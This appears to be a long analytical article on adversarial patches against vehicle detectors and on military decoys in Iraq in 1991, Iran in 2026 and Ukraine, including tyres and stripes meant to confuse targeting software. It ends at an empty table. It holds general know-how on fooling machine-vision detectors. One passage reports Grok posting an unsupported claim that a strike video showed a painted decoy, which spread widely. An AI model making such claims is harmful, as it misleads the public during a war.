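For the physical test, the researchers used two die-cast model vehicles at one twentieth of full size. Photographed from 2 m, a model at this scale looks as large in the picture as the real vehicle does from 40 m. They printed the decal at a matching scale and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a model with and without the decal. Of these, 21 pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range, and RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph in those pairs, with or without the decal.

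This does not mean that the true success rate is zero. If a decal works with probability $p$, the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to a chosen level $\alpha$, here 5%:

$$p_{max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

With 21 failures, the bound is 13.3%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect, and caution doctors against concluding that the treatment is harmless.

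Shrestha and colleagues compare the 13.3% bound with a simulated rate of 12.1% for views from nearly straight above. The simulated rate is below the bound, so the test does not rule out that the decal works as well in print as in simulation. However, three more failures would have lowered the bound to 11.7%, so whether the simulated rate falls above or below it should carry little weight.

The 12.1% figure is also a doubtful basis for comparison. SegFormer-B0 missed 28.9% of vehicles seen from within 10 degrees of vertical, while no detector missed more than 11% at any angle. RetinaNet's simulated rate of 5.1% is a better comparison, because RetinaNet was the model run on the photographs. A decal that worked 5.1% of the time would have about a one-in-three chance of failing 21 times in a row.

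The formula assumes independent trials, but these were not independent because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If each position counts as one trial, the bound rises to 35%.

The researchers left out the three closest pairs because they corresponded to heights below the simulated range. RetinaNet detected the vehicle without the decal in two of those pairs, and in one of the two it missed the vehicle with the decal on, which was the decal's only success in the session. This fits the simulated trend with height, but two pairs are too few to estimate a success rate. Within the simulated range, the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence by 0.024 on average, and nearly all of that came from one camera position. Excluding that position, the average drop was 0.003.

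A more basic problem is that the printed test could not cover the models the decal had fooled on screen. On the clean photographs, the segmentation model outlined the toy vehicle well enough to test in only 5 of 24 cases, so the researchers gave no printed success rate for it. That left a detector that the decal had hardly affected in simulation either.

A badly computed patch can also produce a null result, which might be mistaken for evidence that the model's design protects it from attack. When the researchers first attacked UPerNet-Swin-T directly, they succeeded on 0.5% of vehicles, about the same as the control. The rate rose to 5.9% after they changed how the algorithm calculated its adjustments. Hartnett and colleagues tried only one method of attack in their desert flights, so the same doubt applies to their result.

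Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a 12.1% success rate from zero would take around 100 usable pairs of photographs, and they suggest moving on to a full-size vehicle outdoors. Detecting the much smaller effect on RetinaNet, 5.1% against the control's 3.4%, would take roughly 2,000 independent photographs for each rate, by the usual calculation for comparing two rates.

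## Launcher hunts in Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026

Researchers have put printed patches on a Jeep, a few ordinary cars and some toys. Evidence about how real missile launchers survive an air search comes from war, and it mostly concerns decoys and hiding. An American-led coalition hunted Iraq's launchers in 1991, and the United States and Israel hunted Iran's in 2026. Both countries used dummy launchers, and both times the attackers struggled to tell how many of the launchers they had hit were real.

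### The Scud hunt

Iraq fired 88 modified Soviet Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War, nearly all at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The modified missiles could fly 600 km but were so inaccurate that at least half would miss by more than 2 km. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the air campaign, called the Scud "a lousy weapon", but Washington pressed him hard to stop the launches because attacks on Israel might draw it into the war and split the coalition.

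The fullest account of the hunt is the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), written by civilian and military analysts who had no access to Iraqi records. Before the war, American intelligence had found 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, and planners hoped that bombing them in the first hours would remove most of the threat. Iraq never fired from these positions, so they served as decoys on the first night, whether or not Iraq had intended this. Iraq relied on mobile launchers, about 36 of them according to postwar intelligence, and had probably sent many into hiding by the end of August 1990.

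The planners also expected to detect mobile launchers before they fired. Soviet crews on exercise and Iraqi crews in the earlier war with Iran had spent a long time at the launch point and sent out radio and radar signals that aircraft could pick up. In 1991 the Iraqis set up much faster and passed orders by landline or courier. They fired more than 80% of their missiles at night and drove off within minutes.

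That left the option of keeping aircraft overhead and attacking a launcher just after it fired. A trial in late 1990, called Touted Gleam, had suggested that this would be hard. American crews searched at night for a real Scud launcher with radar and infrared cameras. Although they had its exact coordinates, the launcher was "virtually impossible to find", especially when the missile was lying flat.

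In the war, patrolling crews saw 42 launches by eye but could seldom locate the launcher precisely enough to bomb it. According to the log for 9 February, the crews of two F-15E strike aircraft watched a missile leave for Israel but could not find its launcher. More F-15Es arrived within five minutes, and their crews could not find it either.

The U.S. Air Force survey attributes the hunt's poor results to the sensors. A launcher looked much like any other large vehicle on radar or infrared, and knowing its position to within a square mile was generally not enough to find it. The Israelis put more of the blame on tactics. Coalition aircraft usually stayed above 15,000 feet (4,600 m) and circled near the launch areas instead of over them. Both explanations may be right, since flying lower would have given the sensors a better view.

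### Ninety claimed kills and none confirmed

Iraq had bought dummy Scud launchers from East Germany and then built its own copies. Some were crude, but United Nations observers who oversaw the destruction of launchers and decoys after the war reported that nobody could tell the best decoys from real launchers by eye at more than 25 yards (23 m).

The aircraft also hit things that nobody had meant as decoys. Tanker trucks on the way to Jordan or Basra looked like launchers in infrared, and a number of them were hit. According to the survey, some Bedouin may have been hit too, because a long, heated tent in a dark desert could look like a Scud under canvas. Such false positives are to be expected when launchers are rare and trucks are common, and in these cases people rather than software made the mistakes.

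| Mobile Scud launchers in 1991 | Number |
|---|---|
| In Iraq before the war, by the postwar estimate | about 36 |
| Strikes that crews reported making on them | about 215 |
| Kills that aircrews claimed | about 80 |
| Kills that American special forces claimed | 9 to 11 |
| Kills by aircraft that the survey could confirm | 0 |
| Launchers that certainly survived | 19 |

The claims total about 90, or two and a half times as many launchers as Iraq is thought to have owned. A-10 attack aircraft crews alone claimed 51, though they may have included launchers for shorter-range rockets. The survey concludes that most, and possibly all, of the objects were decoys, tankers or other things that resembled a Scud launcher, though a handful may have been real. The Pentagon repeated the finding in GulfLINK's *Scud Oxidizer Incidents*, a later paper for veterans.

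The 36 is an estimate, and the 19 includes only launchers that certainly survived, so the difference of 17 is not a reliable count of the launchers the coalition destroyed.

On 30 January 1991, Central Command, which ran the war, showed reporters video from an F-15E as proof that its crew had destroyed at least three launchers and perhaps seven. Analysts later thought the vehicles were far more likely commercial fuel trucks.

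Accounts of the effort also differ. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* gives 2,493 sorties (individual aircraft flights) against Scud targets, while the survey counts about 1,460 strikes. Most of the difference comes from about 1,000 sorties that the survey's figure leaves out because they set out to hunt Scuds, found none and bombed something else. Adding them brings the survey's total to about 2,460. The magazine's figure also includes some support flights.

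Only about 15% of the 1,460 strikes were aimed at mobile launchers. Nearly half hit fixed sites or places where a launcher might hide, such as culverts and road bridges, and about 30% hit factories and other facilities. The hunt used nearly 20% of all F-15E sorties in the war. In a later study of missile defence, Kipphut concluded from the war that finding and destroying mobile launchers takes a great deal of time and resources.

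The hunt may still have reduced launches. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and 55 in the remaining 36 days, or 1.5 a day. According to the survey, constant patrols plausibly caused much of this drop by forcing crews to stay hidden and move carefully. But launches picked up again in the last two weeks. The launch rate had fallen by two thirds without one confirmed kill from the air, so it was a poor guide to how many launchers Iraq had left.

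### Dummy launchers in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and bombed it for about 40 days, until a ceasefire in April. American intelligence reported that Iran was using many decoys, including dummy launchers, according to The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report of 3 April. Analysts did not know how many of the launchers in the strike reports were real. The Algemeiner's *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes* (2026) says many of the sites struck were thought to contain dummy installations. The Week's *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours* (2026) reports that decoys had seriously affected American estimates of what Iran had left.

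The 1991 hunt helps explain this difficulty. A crew sees the target through a sensor and then sees an explosion. If a good dummy can deceive a person standing 25 yards away, its burnt remains will be hard to identify from the air. United Nations teams could examine the decoys and surviving launchers in Iraq after the war, but nobody could do that openly in Iran during the fighting.

Dummies were only part of Iran's protection. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s Missile and Drone Arsenal Remains Potent* (2026) reports that crews fired and moved on before anyone could track them, and that Iran was keeping more of its launchers in bunkers and caves. In The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says*, Western intelligence officials also said that Iran had scattered its launchers across the country and kept moving them between sites. It could also reopen a bombed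 bunker within hours. A strike report might therefore describe a dummy, a wreck, or a launcher that was back in service the next day.

### The competing counts

By early April, American and Israeli estimates of how many Iranian launchers had survived differed widely. CNN reported on 2 April that US intelligence thought about half were intact, and the Pentagon called the story "completely wrong", according to Middle East Eye's *Iran still maintains half its missile launchers and drones, US assessment finds* (2026). Israeli officers said only 20% to 25% still worked. The two countries' agencies apparently used different criteria, according to the Soufan Center.

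The most detailed count comes from the Israeli military, which reported at the end of the campaign that it had destroyed or disabled about 330 of 470 ballistic missile launchers, according to a CBS report cited by Chomsky in *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*. Strikes had destroyed more than 230 outright, and another 100 or so were unusable because bombs had closed the entrances to their tunnels. American officials told CBS that about 60% of Iran's launchers were intact.

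The figures rose again in May. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, reports that classified American assessments from early that month found Iran still had about 70% of its mobile launchers. The Washington Post had reported 75% a week earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Whose count | Share left | What it counts | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
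| 2 April | US intelligence, through CNN | about 50% | Launchers still intact | Middle East Eye |
| By 6 April | Israeli officers | 20–25% | Launchers still operational | The Soufan Center |
| End of campaign, about 8 April | Israeli military | 30% (140 of 470) | Launchers neither destroyed nor disabled, mainly long-range | Chomsky |
| April | US officials, through CBS | 60% | Launchers still intact | Chomsky |
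| Early May | US intelligence, through The Washington Post | about 75% | Mobile launchers Iran kept | Oman Observer |
| Early May | US intelligence, through The New York Times | about 70% | Mobile launchers Iran still fielded | Oman Observer |

Central Command was much more optimistic in public. It estimated on 8 April that most of Iran's launchers were gone, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that the campaign had made Iran's military ineffective "for years to come". The later reports rely on anonymous officials, but they are more consistent with one another than with Hegseth's claim.

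### What the tunnels explain

Much of the gap in April depends on whether a trapped launcher counts as a lost one. Taking away all 330 launchers on the Israeli list leaves 140, or 30%. Taking away only the 230 that Israel says it destroyed leaves 240:

$$\frac{470-230}{470} \approx 51\%$$

This is almost exactly the American figure of half. The two sides could have agreed about every strike and still published 30% and 50%.

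Iran also had a good chance of recovering the trapped launchers. American commanders had few bombs that could reach deep bunkers and wanted to keep some for a possible war in Asia, so they often sealed the entrances instead of destroying what was inside. CNN found that strikes had hit 77% of the tunnel entrances it could see, but that activity at those sites soon resumed. According to the American assessments, Iran had regained access to about 90% of its underground missile facilities by early May.

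However, digging out tunnels cannot explain the later figures. If Iran recovered every trapped launcher, it would have 240 of the 470, but 60% to 75% of 470 is 282 to 353. Either the American count included launchers that Israel's did not, or fewer than 230 real launchers had been destroyed for good.

Israel's figures mainly concern long-range missiles that can reach its territory, while Iran also has many shorter-range ones, which it fired at the Gulf states. Suppose the American count added $S$ short-range launchers, all of them intact. The share surviving, $r$, would be

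$$r = \frac{240+S}{470+S}$$

Suppose instead that both countries counted the same 470 launchers, but that a share $d$ of the 230 kills were dummies. Then

$$r = \frac{470-230(1-d)}{470}$$

The table shows how large $S$ alone or $d$ alone would have to be to produce each American figure if Iran had recovered all the trapped launchers.

| Share surviving | Extra short-range launchers needed | Share of the 230 kills that were dummies |
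|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 105 | 18% |
| 70% | about 300 | 39% |
| 75% | 450 | 49% |

Either column, or a mixture of the two, could account for the reports. Repairs would have the same effect as dummies in this calculation, because a launcher that Israel counted as destroyed would be back in use. The effect of decoys therefore remains unmeasured, because the published numbers are consistent with decoys absorbing anywhere from none to almost half of the successful strikes.

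The same subtraction for 1991 would have left Iraq with about minus 54 launchers, so the claims were obviously wrong. It would not reveal a similar error in the Iranian figures, because Israel's figure of 230 is well below 470 and would look just as plausible if half of the wrecks were decoys made of wood and sheet metal.

The number of launchers Iran started with is also uncertain, as estimates of its missile stock illustrate. An Israeli estimate put the prewar stock at close to 2,500 ballistic missiles, and official reports from Israel and the Gulf suggest that Iran fired at least 1,850, according to The Spokesman-Review. Yet according to the American assessments in May, Iran still had about 70% of its prewar missiles. If the 1,850 were all part of the missing 30%, Iran began with more than 6,000. The American figure includes some cruise missiles, and Iran may have built a few replacements,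 but the two estimates probably cover different sets of weapons. A percentage of launchers is just as hard to interpret unless the source also states what it is a percentage of.

### Fewer launches, and the latest estimate

American officials also cited the fall in launches, and Hegseth said on 19 March that ballistic missile attacks on American forces were down 90% since the start of the war. The drop was larger than in Iraq, but its cause is just as unclear. US officials thought Iran was rationing its missiles, and in early April it could still fire 15 to 30 ballistic missiles a day. On 3 April the United Arab Emirates recorded its heaviest day of attacks since 8 March.

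The latest American assessment, from November, put Iran's stock at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Israeli news site ynet (2026). US intelligence agencies had low confidence in that range. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* explains that officials struggled to track how many missiles were in storage and how many were ready to fire. Iran had been rebuilding its stock, mostly from parts it had put aside before the war. Because the estimate covers only missiles, it does not update the launcher figures from May or help to separate real launchers from dummies.

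### Painted aircraft

In March 2026, many people shared claims that Israel and the United States had bombed pictures of aircraft painted on the ground. This was the most popular story about Iranian decoys, but it did not involve launchers.

On 4 March the Israeli military published infrared footage of a strike on what it said was an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, as The JC (2026) reported. Viewers noticed that the rotor blades looked the same before and after the explosion, and concluded that the helicopter was a painting. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting* also reports two arguments against this. Some viewers thought the way the smoke moved showed that a real object was there, and X users argued in a note attached to one post that a painting could hardly reproduce the heat pattern in the footage, with its cool shadows. Neither argument is conclusive, because the clip is short and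 grainy. No official has confirmed that the helicopter was a decoy.

The next day, what looked like a satellite photograph appeared on Telegram and seemed to prove the story. It showed an airfield with two painted jets and a bomb crater where a third had been. *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (Manojlović, 2026) reports that the image carried an invisible watermark that Google adds to images from its AI models. The painted jets were identical and much too large for the buildings nearby, and the crater was oddly symmetrical. An information warfare analyst quoted by AFP also identified the image as AI-generated.

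The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika traced a second video, supposedly of an American strike on a painted F-14 fighter, to the Israeli military, which had posted it in June 2025 and said it showed a strike on two F-14s in Tehran. Iran said at the time that the jets were mock-ups, and it is still unclear whether they were. Grok, the AI assistant on X, generated a reply saying that the clip showed a painted decoy, which received more than 400,000 views.

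Some of the claims do come from Iran. VietNamNet's *Iran tiết lộ chiêu thức mới nhằm đánh lừa máy bay Mỹ* relays an Iranian news agency's report, based on unnamed sources, that Iran moved its fighter jets underground before the war and left three-dimensional paintings in their place. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no evidence that the government had confirmed this. In July, Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) said that footage of later American strikes showed hits on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an interest in making the strikes look wasteful.

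Iran may have painted aircraft on its airfields, but no public evidence establishes that a painting drew a strike. The evidence for dummy launchers is better because it comes from American intelligence, which had little reason to exaggerate its own side's mistakes.

### The part played by software

People did the looking in 1991, whereas by 2026 both attackers had AI systems for handling intelligence, though public sources are vague about what those systems did. NPR's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026) quotes an Israeli defence official as saying that Israel found Iran's supreme leader through hacked traffic cameras in Tehran. The Financial Times reported that Israel combined the camera footage with billions of other pieces of data to build a list of targets, but NPR could not independently confirm this. An Israeli journalist who covers cybersecurity told NPR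 that Israel "used, or very likely used" advanced methods of combining data that most people would call AI.

None of this shows that a detector picked out missile launchers in drone or satellite images, or how often one mistook a dummy for a real launcher. A system that combines phone records, camera footage and informants' reports can point to a launcher without recognising its shape. If a detector did search the images, a good dummy would probably have deceived both the detector and people without any adversarial pattern.

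Accounts of the two campaigns show no sign of adversarial patches. These did not exist in 1991, when there were no modern detectors to fool. The reports on Iran describe dummies, tunnels and constant movement, and NPR's article on deception and AI in the war does not mention printed patterns. Their absence from these reports is only weak evidence that nobody tried them, since Iran would have good reason to keep a working patch secret.

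## Dummy launchers and disguised equipment in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine film their drone strikes and publish many of the videos, so outsiders can sometimes tell whether a target was real. But the public record is biased, because armies rarely admit to hitting a dummy and have good reason to keep quiet about their own dummies that work. Ukraine's General Staff refused to discuss the subject with Ukrainska Pravda for its article *Destroy me quickly* (2024). Much of what is known comes from decoy makers, who have an interest in praising their products.

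### Wooden rocket launchers

In the summer of 2022, Ukraine began using HIMARS, an American truck-mounted launcher whose rockets could hit targets 50 miles (80 km) away. Russia's defence minister ordered his generals to make such weapons priority targets, and Ukraine built wooden copies. In August, The Washington Post reported that Russian drone crews had seen the copies and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles at them. The copies had to deceive whoever was watching the drone's video. The Post gave no indication that recognition software was involved.

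The figure of 10 comes from one senior Ukrainian official, who spoke anonymously about the decoys' first few weeks in the field. Ukrainska Pravda later shortened this period to one week. Russia's claims provide some indirect support. According to an American diplomat, Russia claimed to have hit more HIMARS than the 16 the United States had sent, and the United States said all 16 were accounted for. Claimed hits also exceeded the number of launchers in Iraq in 1991. But Russia often exaggerated its successes, so the excess claims can't be treated as a count of dummies.

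A large Ukrainian company built a more ambitious copy on a truck that a crew could drive. Someone who worked on it told Ukrainska Pravda that only an expert could tell it from a real launcher, by the sound of the gears. It was meant to draw missiles and also to expose informants. A team in another vehicle looked for people who were reporting the launcher's movements to Russia, so the copy had to deceive people at the roadside as well as drone crews.

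Other evidence comes from Russian videos. One shows a drone homing in on what Russia presented as a Ukrainian M270, a rocket launcher similar to HIMARS. According to Forces News, it was an inflatable designed by Victor Talanov, who once made bouncy castles. In July 2024, Russia said that its Iskander ballistic missiles had hit two launchers of the Patriot air defence system near the port of Yuzhne. Ukraine's air force commander replied that they were decoys (Reuters, in the Oman Daily Observer, 2024). Both sides had a motive for their claims, and the dispute remains open.

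In January 2026 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, hit what looked like an F-16 fighter at an airfield about 200 km behind the front. This is the clearest case because Rubicon admitted that the jet was fake, according to Večernji list's *Neugodno iznenađenje*. The drone's camera had recorded drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. The crew either did not notice in time or preferred to hit a doubtful target rather than waste the flight.

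### The dummy Kozerog

Russian troops use dummies to protect real weapons nearby. In December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published drone footage of a dummy Kozerog, a Russian mobile launcher, standing in plain view at a Russian position. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, explained in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* that Ukrainian drone crews search for the weapon responsible after Russian artillery fires. They may spot the exposed dummy first and stop looking, while the real weapon sits close by under much better camouflage.

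Falin described a similar trick in which the Russians camouflaged a damaged tank to look like the working tank that had just fired, and kept the working one in a separate shelter. Both tricks depend on someone in a hurry accepting the first plausible target.

The footage shows that the dummy existed and that one crew recognized it, but not how many crews it had fooled before. A dummy that worked would not have appeared in a Ukrainian video of this kind. If real positions are often close to dummies, a crew that spots a dummy also knows where to search next.

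In Focus's *Навіть тепловий слід лишають* (2024), Oleh Kostiukov, a former soldier whose team makes decoys, says Ukrainian gunners also leave dummy guns at their firing positions. While part of a self-propelled gun's crew prepares to fire, the others assemble the dummy. The real gun fires and drives away. The Russians work out where the shots came from and send a drone, which finds spent shell cases, tracks and the dummy. The real shell cases and tracks make the dummy more convincing than it would be in an empty field.

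Two members of a Russian volunteer drone unit said that Ukraine had left decoys in view along the bank of the Dnipro while it kept its armour in factory hangars at Nikopol, according to Life.ru's *ВСУ пытаются подставлять цели-муляжи под обстрелы российских войск в зоне СВО*. They said they had found the hangars anyway and broken through the doors with drones.

### Decoys under closer inspection

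Volunteers made some of the war's first dummies from metal, wood and plastic drainpipes. These imitated the Stugna, a Ukrainian anti-tank missile launcher, and cost about $100 each at first and $26 later, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Britain has since supplied flat-pack copies of the weapons it donated. Britain also wanted them to make the number of weapons at the front look larger, because it had not given many real ones, a Royal Air Force officer explained in Ukrainska Pravda's *UK sends "Ikea-style" mock-ups of weapons to Ukraine to fool Russians* (2025).

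A satellite image or a quick pass by a drone may not reveal a crude copy, but a drone that stays overhead gives its crew time to notice flaws. Glavcom's *Росія отримала нові приманки для українських дронів* (2026) lists signs that have exposed Russian inflatables, including a sagging gun barrel and the absence of tracks in the ground. Checking for tracks is not conclusive, because the Russians can make false ones.

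Ukrainian troops surround dummies with wheel ruts, ammunition crates and even toilets, according to the BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns*. An officer of the 33rd Brigade recalled a visiting commander who mistook dummies for real artillery and demanded to know who had ordered it to deploy there. After taking Avdiivka in 2024, Russian troops found a dummy radar and wrote that it was hard to recognise as a fake even on the ground. United Nations observers had said the same of Iraq's best dummy Scuds.

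Because of thermal cameras, an accurate shape is no longer enough at night. Kostiukov says his dummies give off heat like a real vehicle. Rusbal, a Russian manufacturer, sells devices that imitate engine heat or soldiers' walkie-talkie traffic, and reflectors that return a radar echo like a vehicle's. UNITED24 Media reports that dummies also imitate equipment that has only recently become a target, such as Starlink satellite terminals.

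Customers appear to have learned the same lesson. In an advertisement for Gauss, a Chinese maker of inflatable weapons, a presenter says a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks and then came back for heating pads and metallic paint, according to Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia*. The advertisement is weak evidence of the sale and even weaker evidence that the products perform well, and nobody independent has confirmed that all of the company's models work in combat. The $121.8 million figure often given for Russia's purchases is also unreliable, because the customs category behind it includes camping and sports equipment, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*.

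Movement and routine are harder to imitate than heat. David Allvin, then chief of staff of the U.S. Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 fighter would be worthless unless it came with a believable pattern of activity. Ukrainian reconnaissance crews who fly over the same ground for months would notice a launcher that never moved. The HIMARS copy with a driver avoided this problem, but it needed a truck and put a crew in danger.

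Even an easily recognised type of decoy can lower the odds that a detected weapon is real, if there are enough of them. The BBC reports that for some types of weapon in Ukraine, at least half of those at the front are imitations. If half of the howitzers were imitations, a detector that never mistook a lorry for a howitzer would still be wrong about half the time when it reported one, unless it could also distinguish wooden decoys from real guns.

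### Tyres on bombers

Russia has altered the appearance of real aircraft, apparently to confuse software. Satellite images from August 2023 show car tyres laid across the wings and fuselage of Tu-95 bombers at Engels-2, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. A year later, Tu-95s at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle, had up to 20 tyres on each wing, according to DroneXL (2024).

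Some observers thought the tyres were meant to shield the aircraft from small explosions. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* argued that they were meant to disrupt the image matching that some cruise missiles use to find their target. An infrared camera in the missile's nose records the scene ahead, and software compares it with stored pictures. A layer of tyres could break up the aircraft's heat pattern so that the two no longer match. Ukraine had received Western missiles with such cameras and was starting to use a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly had one too.

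Russia has not explained why it put tyres on its aircraft. The closest thing to an official explanation came from Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, who said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. She was describing an effect on models, and she did not say which models or how large the effect was. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* nevertheless treats her statement as confirmation of Russia's motive.

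Nobody has published hit rates for aircraft with and without tyres, so it is unknown whether the tyres ever saved a bomber. They would not deceive a person, but they could plausibly weaken an automated detector. Even a square of random noise did so in the Dutch tests on planes, and tyres are a crude version of the same thing.

Russia also painted outlines of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, next to a real one. Unlike the supposed paintings in Iran, these appear in authentic satellite photographs. No public evidence suggests that a missile ever targeted one.

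### Stripes on trucks

In June 2026, Russian army trucks appeared with black and white stripes. Ukraine had been using drones with recognition software against supply traffic far behind the front, and a monitoring group located 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May. The stripes resemble the dazzle paint of the First World War, which was meant to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's speed and direction.

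Two specialists thought the paint might work. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that patterns missing from a detector's training images would certainly affect its performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas agreed, but expected any one design to work only briefly, because the Ukrainians could retrain the software on pictures of striped trucks. The Russians could then repaint the trucks, and photographs of one with black and white swirls soon appeared.

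The Russian stripes are the closest thing to an adversarial patch in the public record of the war, but there is no sign that the Russians computed them against a model. This matters because, in tests by Sun and colleagues, random noise on vehicle roofs hardly affected the YOLOv8 detector, while a computed pattern weakened it badly. The stripes cover the whole truck, which may help, but they can still only work by being unfamiliar to the detector.

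Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems* notes that paint may have little effect on thermal cameras and that stripes may make a truck easier for a human operator to spot in open country. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, said only that the Russians kept testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians kept adapting.

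### What the drones' software decides

The greatest threat to the striped trucks was the Hornet, a drone made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy. Its makers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*. Software may flag a vehicle, the operator selects it, and the drone then attacks by itself. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Pět metrů nad zemí a dvousetkilometrová rychlost. Tenhle dron odříznul Krym*, which draws on Russian examinations of wreckage, the Hornet locks on to a target from half a kilometre away and flies at 200 km/h. At that speed, it reaches the target about nine seconds after locking on.

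A cheaper Ukrainian drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, works on the same principle. A pilot steers this small first-person-view (FPV) drone through its camera, and a computer takes over for the last 500 m. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its developer, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, describes the image recognition as simple compared with the AI in a data centre or a self-driving car. NPR reports that Russia also deploys AI-enabled drones, but far less is public about their software.

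Sources disagree about how much the Hornet drone's software decides. Some experts think the Hornet can find and strike a target on its own. Brave1's spokesman says a human authorises every strike. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin dismisses talk of "smart AI" and says the Hornet runs preset algorithms for navigation and recognition, though a preset algorithm can still choose a target.

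Stripes could help a truck while software is searching for targets, because an operator watching several drones may look only at what the software flags. Once the operator has noticed the truck himself, the stripes have to disrupt the guidance software, which only needs to follow one object for a few seconds. A dummy has to pass as real while the operator is choosing a target. After that, the guidance software can follow it as readily as a real gun. The Ukrainian analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such software compares camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does. It would probably not take account of missing tracks.

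No public figures show how often either side's software mistakes a dummy for a real target, but the Russians seem to believe it can happen. In November 2026 they were placing uniformed mannequins beside mock machine guns on pickup trucks, along roads that Ukrainian drones patrol. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* says the mannequins were likely meant for the Hornet-2's machine vision, but that there is no reliable data on whether they work.

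### Maurin's case for deceiving the whole chain

In October 2026, Maurin argued in War on the Rocks that armies should stop thinking of decoys as single objects that fool single observers. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and now runs Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signals of military units.

Maurin argues that drones have made it impossible to hide a force while it moves. Since the enemy will see something, the defender should supply a false picture. Today that picture passes through a chain of sensors, software that classifies what they record, and people or programs that decide what to attack. Maurin wants deception to target the whole chain, including how quickly it produces decisions. Dummies, radio signals and real movements should all support the same false picture, and units from a section of a few soldiers up to a corps should coordinate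 them.

Maurin's main example is a radio call from January 2025, when the command post did not know who held a certain trench. Maurin pretended to be calling from it and asked for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the trench.

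That was a human reaction to a human voice. Maurin acknowledges this, calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting chain is automated. A classifier might accept a false signal and add a false target to the enemy's picture, or it might reject the signal after using some of its capacity or an analyst's attention. The second idea is more convincing for people than for software, because a computer can dismiss another object with almost no computation, while an analyst loses time over each dummy.

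Maurin also expects any success to be brief. Once the enemy has enough confirmed examples of a fake, it can train a model to recognise that fake, and the false signal then identifies the decoy. Nobody knows how long that takes. In 2024 Moore complained of a process in which retraining took six months, long enough for the other side to replace the tyres with something else.

Maurin also describes a larger operation, Vivaldi, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. The corps's commander called deception a key factor. But the corps also struck Russian drone crews and jamming equipment, and by its own account helped to suppress about 20,000 drones, so deception's effect can't be separated from the effects of these other actions.

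Maurin would judge a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on attacking it than the defender spent on it, and by whether it gives the defender more freedom of action, such as a safe route for an advance. Freedom of action is much harder to measure than money, and an army that has bought many decoys will be inclined to believe they have increased it. Decoys can also reduce it. A decoy maker who spoke anonymously to Ukrainska Pravda warned that careless use of dummies leads the enemy to scout more thoroughly before firing, which puts the real equipment at greater risk.

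### What a decoy costs and what it draws

The first of Maurin's tests is simple arithmetic. For a decoy that the enemy destroys, the defender's gain is

$$G = W - D + qV$$

$W$ is the price of the weapon the attacker uses up, and $D$ is the price of the decoy. Attacking may also reveal the attacker's position, as DW noted of Russian fire at the wooden HIMARS. $V$ is the value of what is at that position, and $q$ is the chance that the defender finds and destroys it.

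The table initially excludes the position. The BBC puts the price of a plywood copy of the M777 howitzer at $500 to $600 and that of a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, at about $35,000. Kostiukov gives $3,000 for his heated dummies, $18,000 for an inflatable and $20,000 to $30,000 for a Lancet. The table uses the midpoint of each range. The $400 for an FPV drone comes from a Ukrainian commander quoted by Maurin, and is for a mass-produced drone without its explosive or any special sensor. The table uses the same figure for Russian drones, on the assumption that Russia pays the same.

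| Russian weapon | Ukrainian decoy | Gain to Ukraine, $W - D$ |
|---|---|---|
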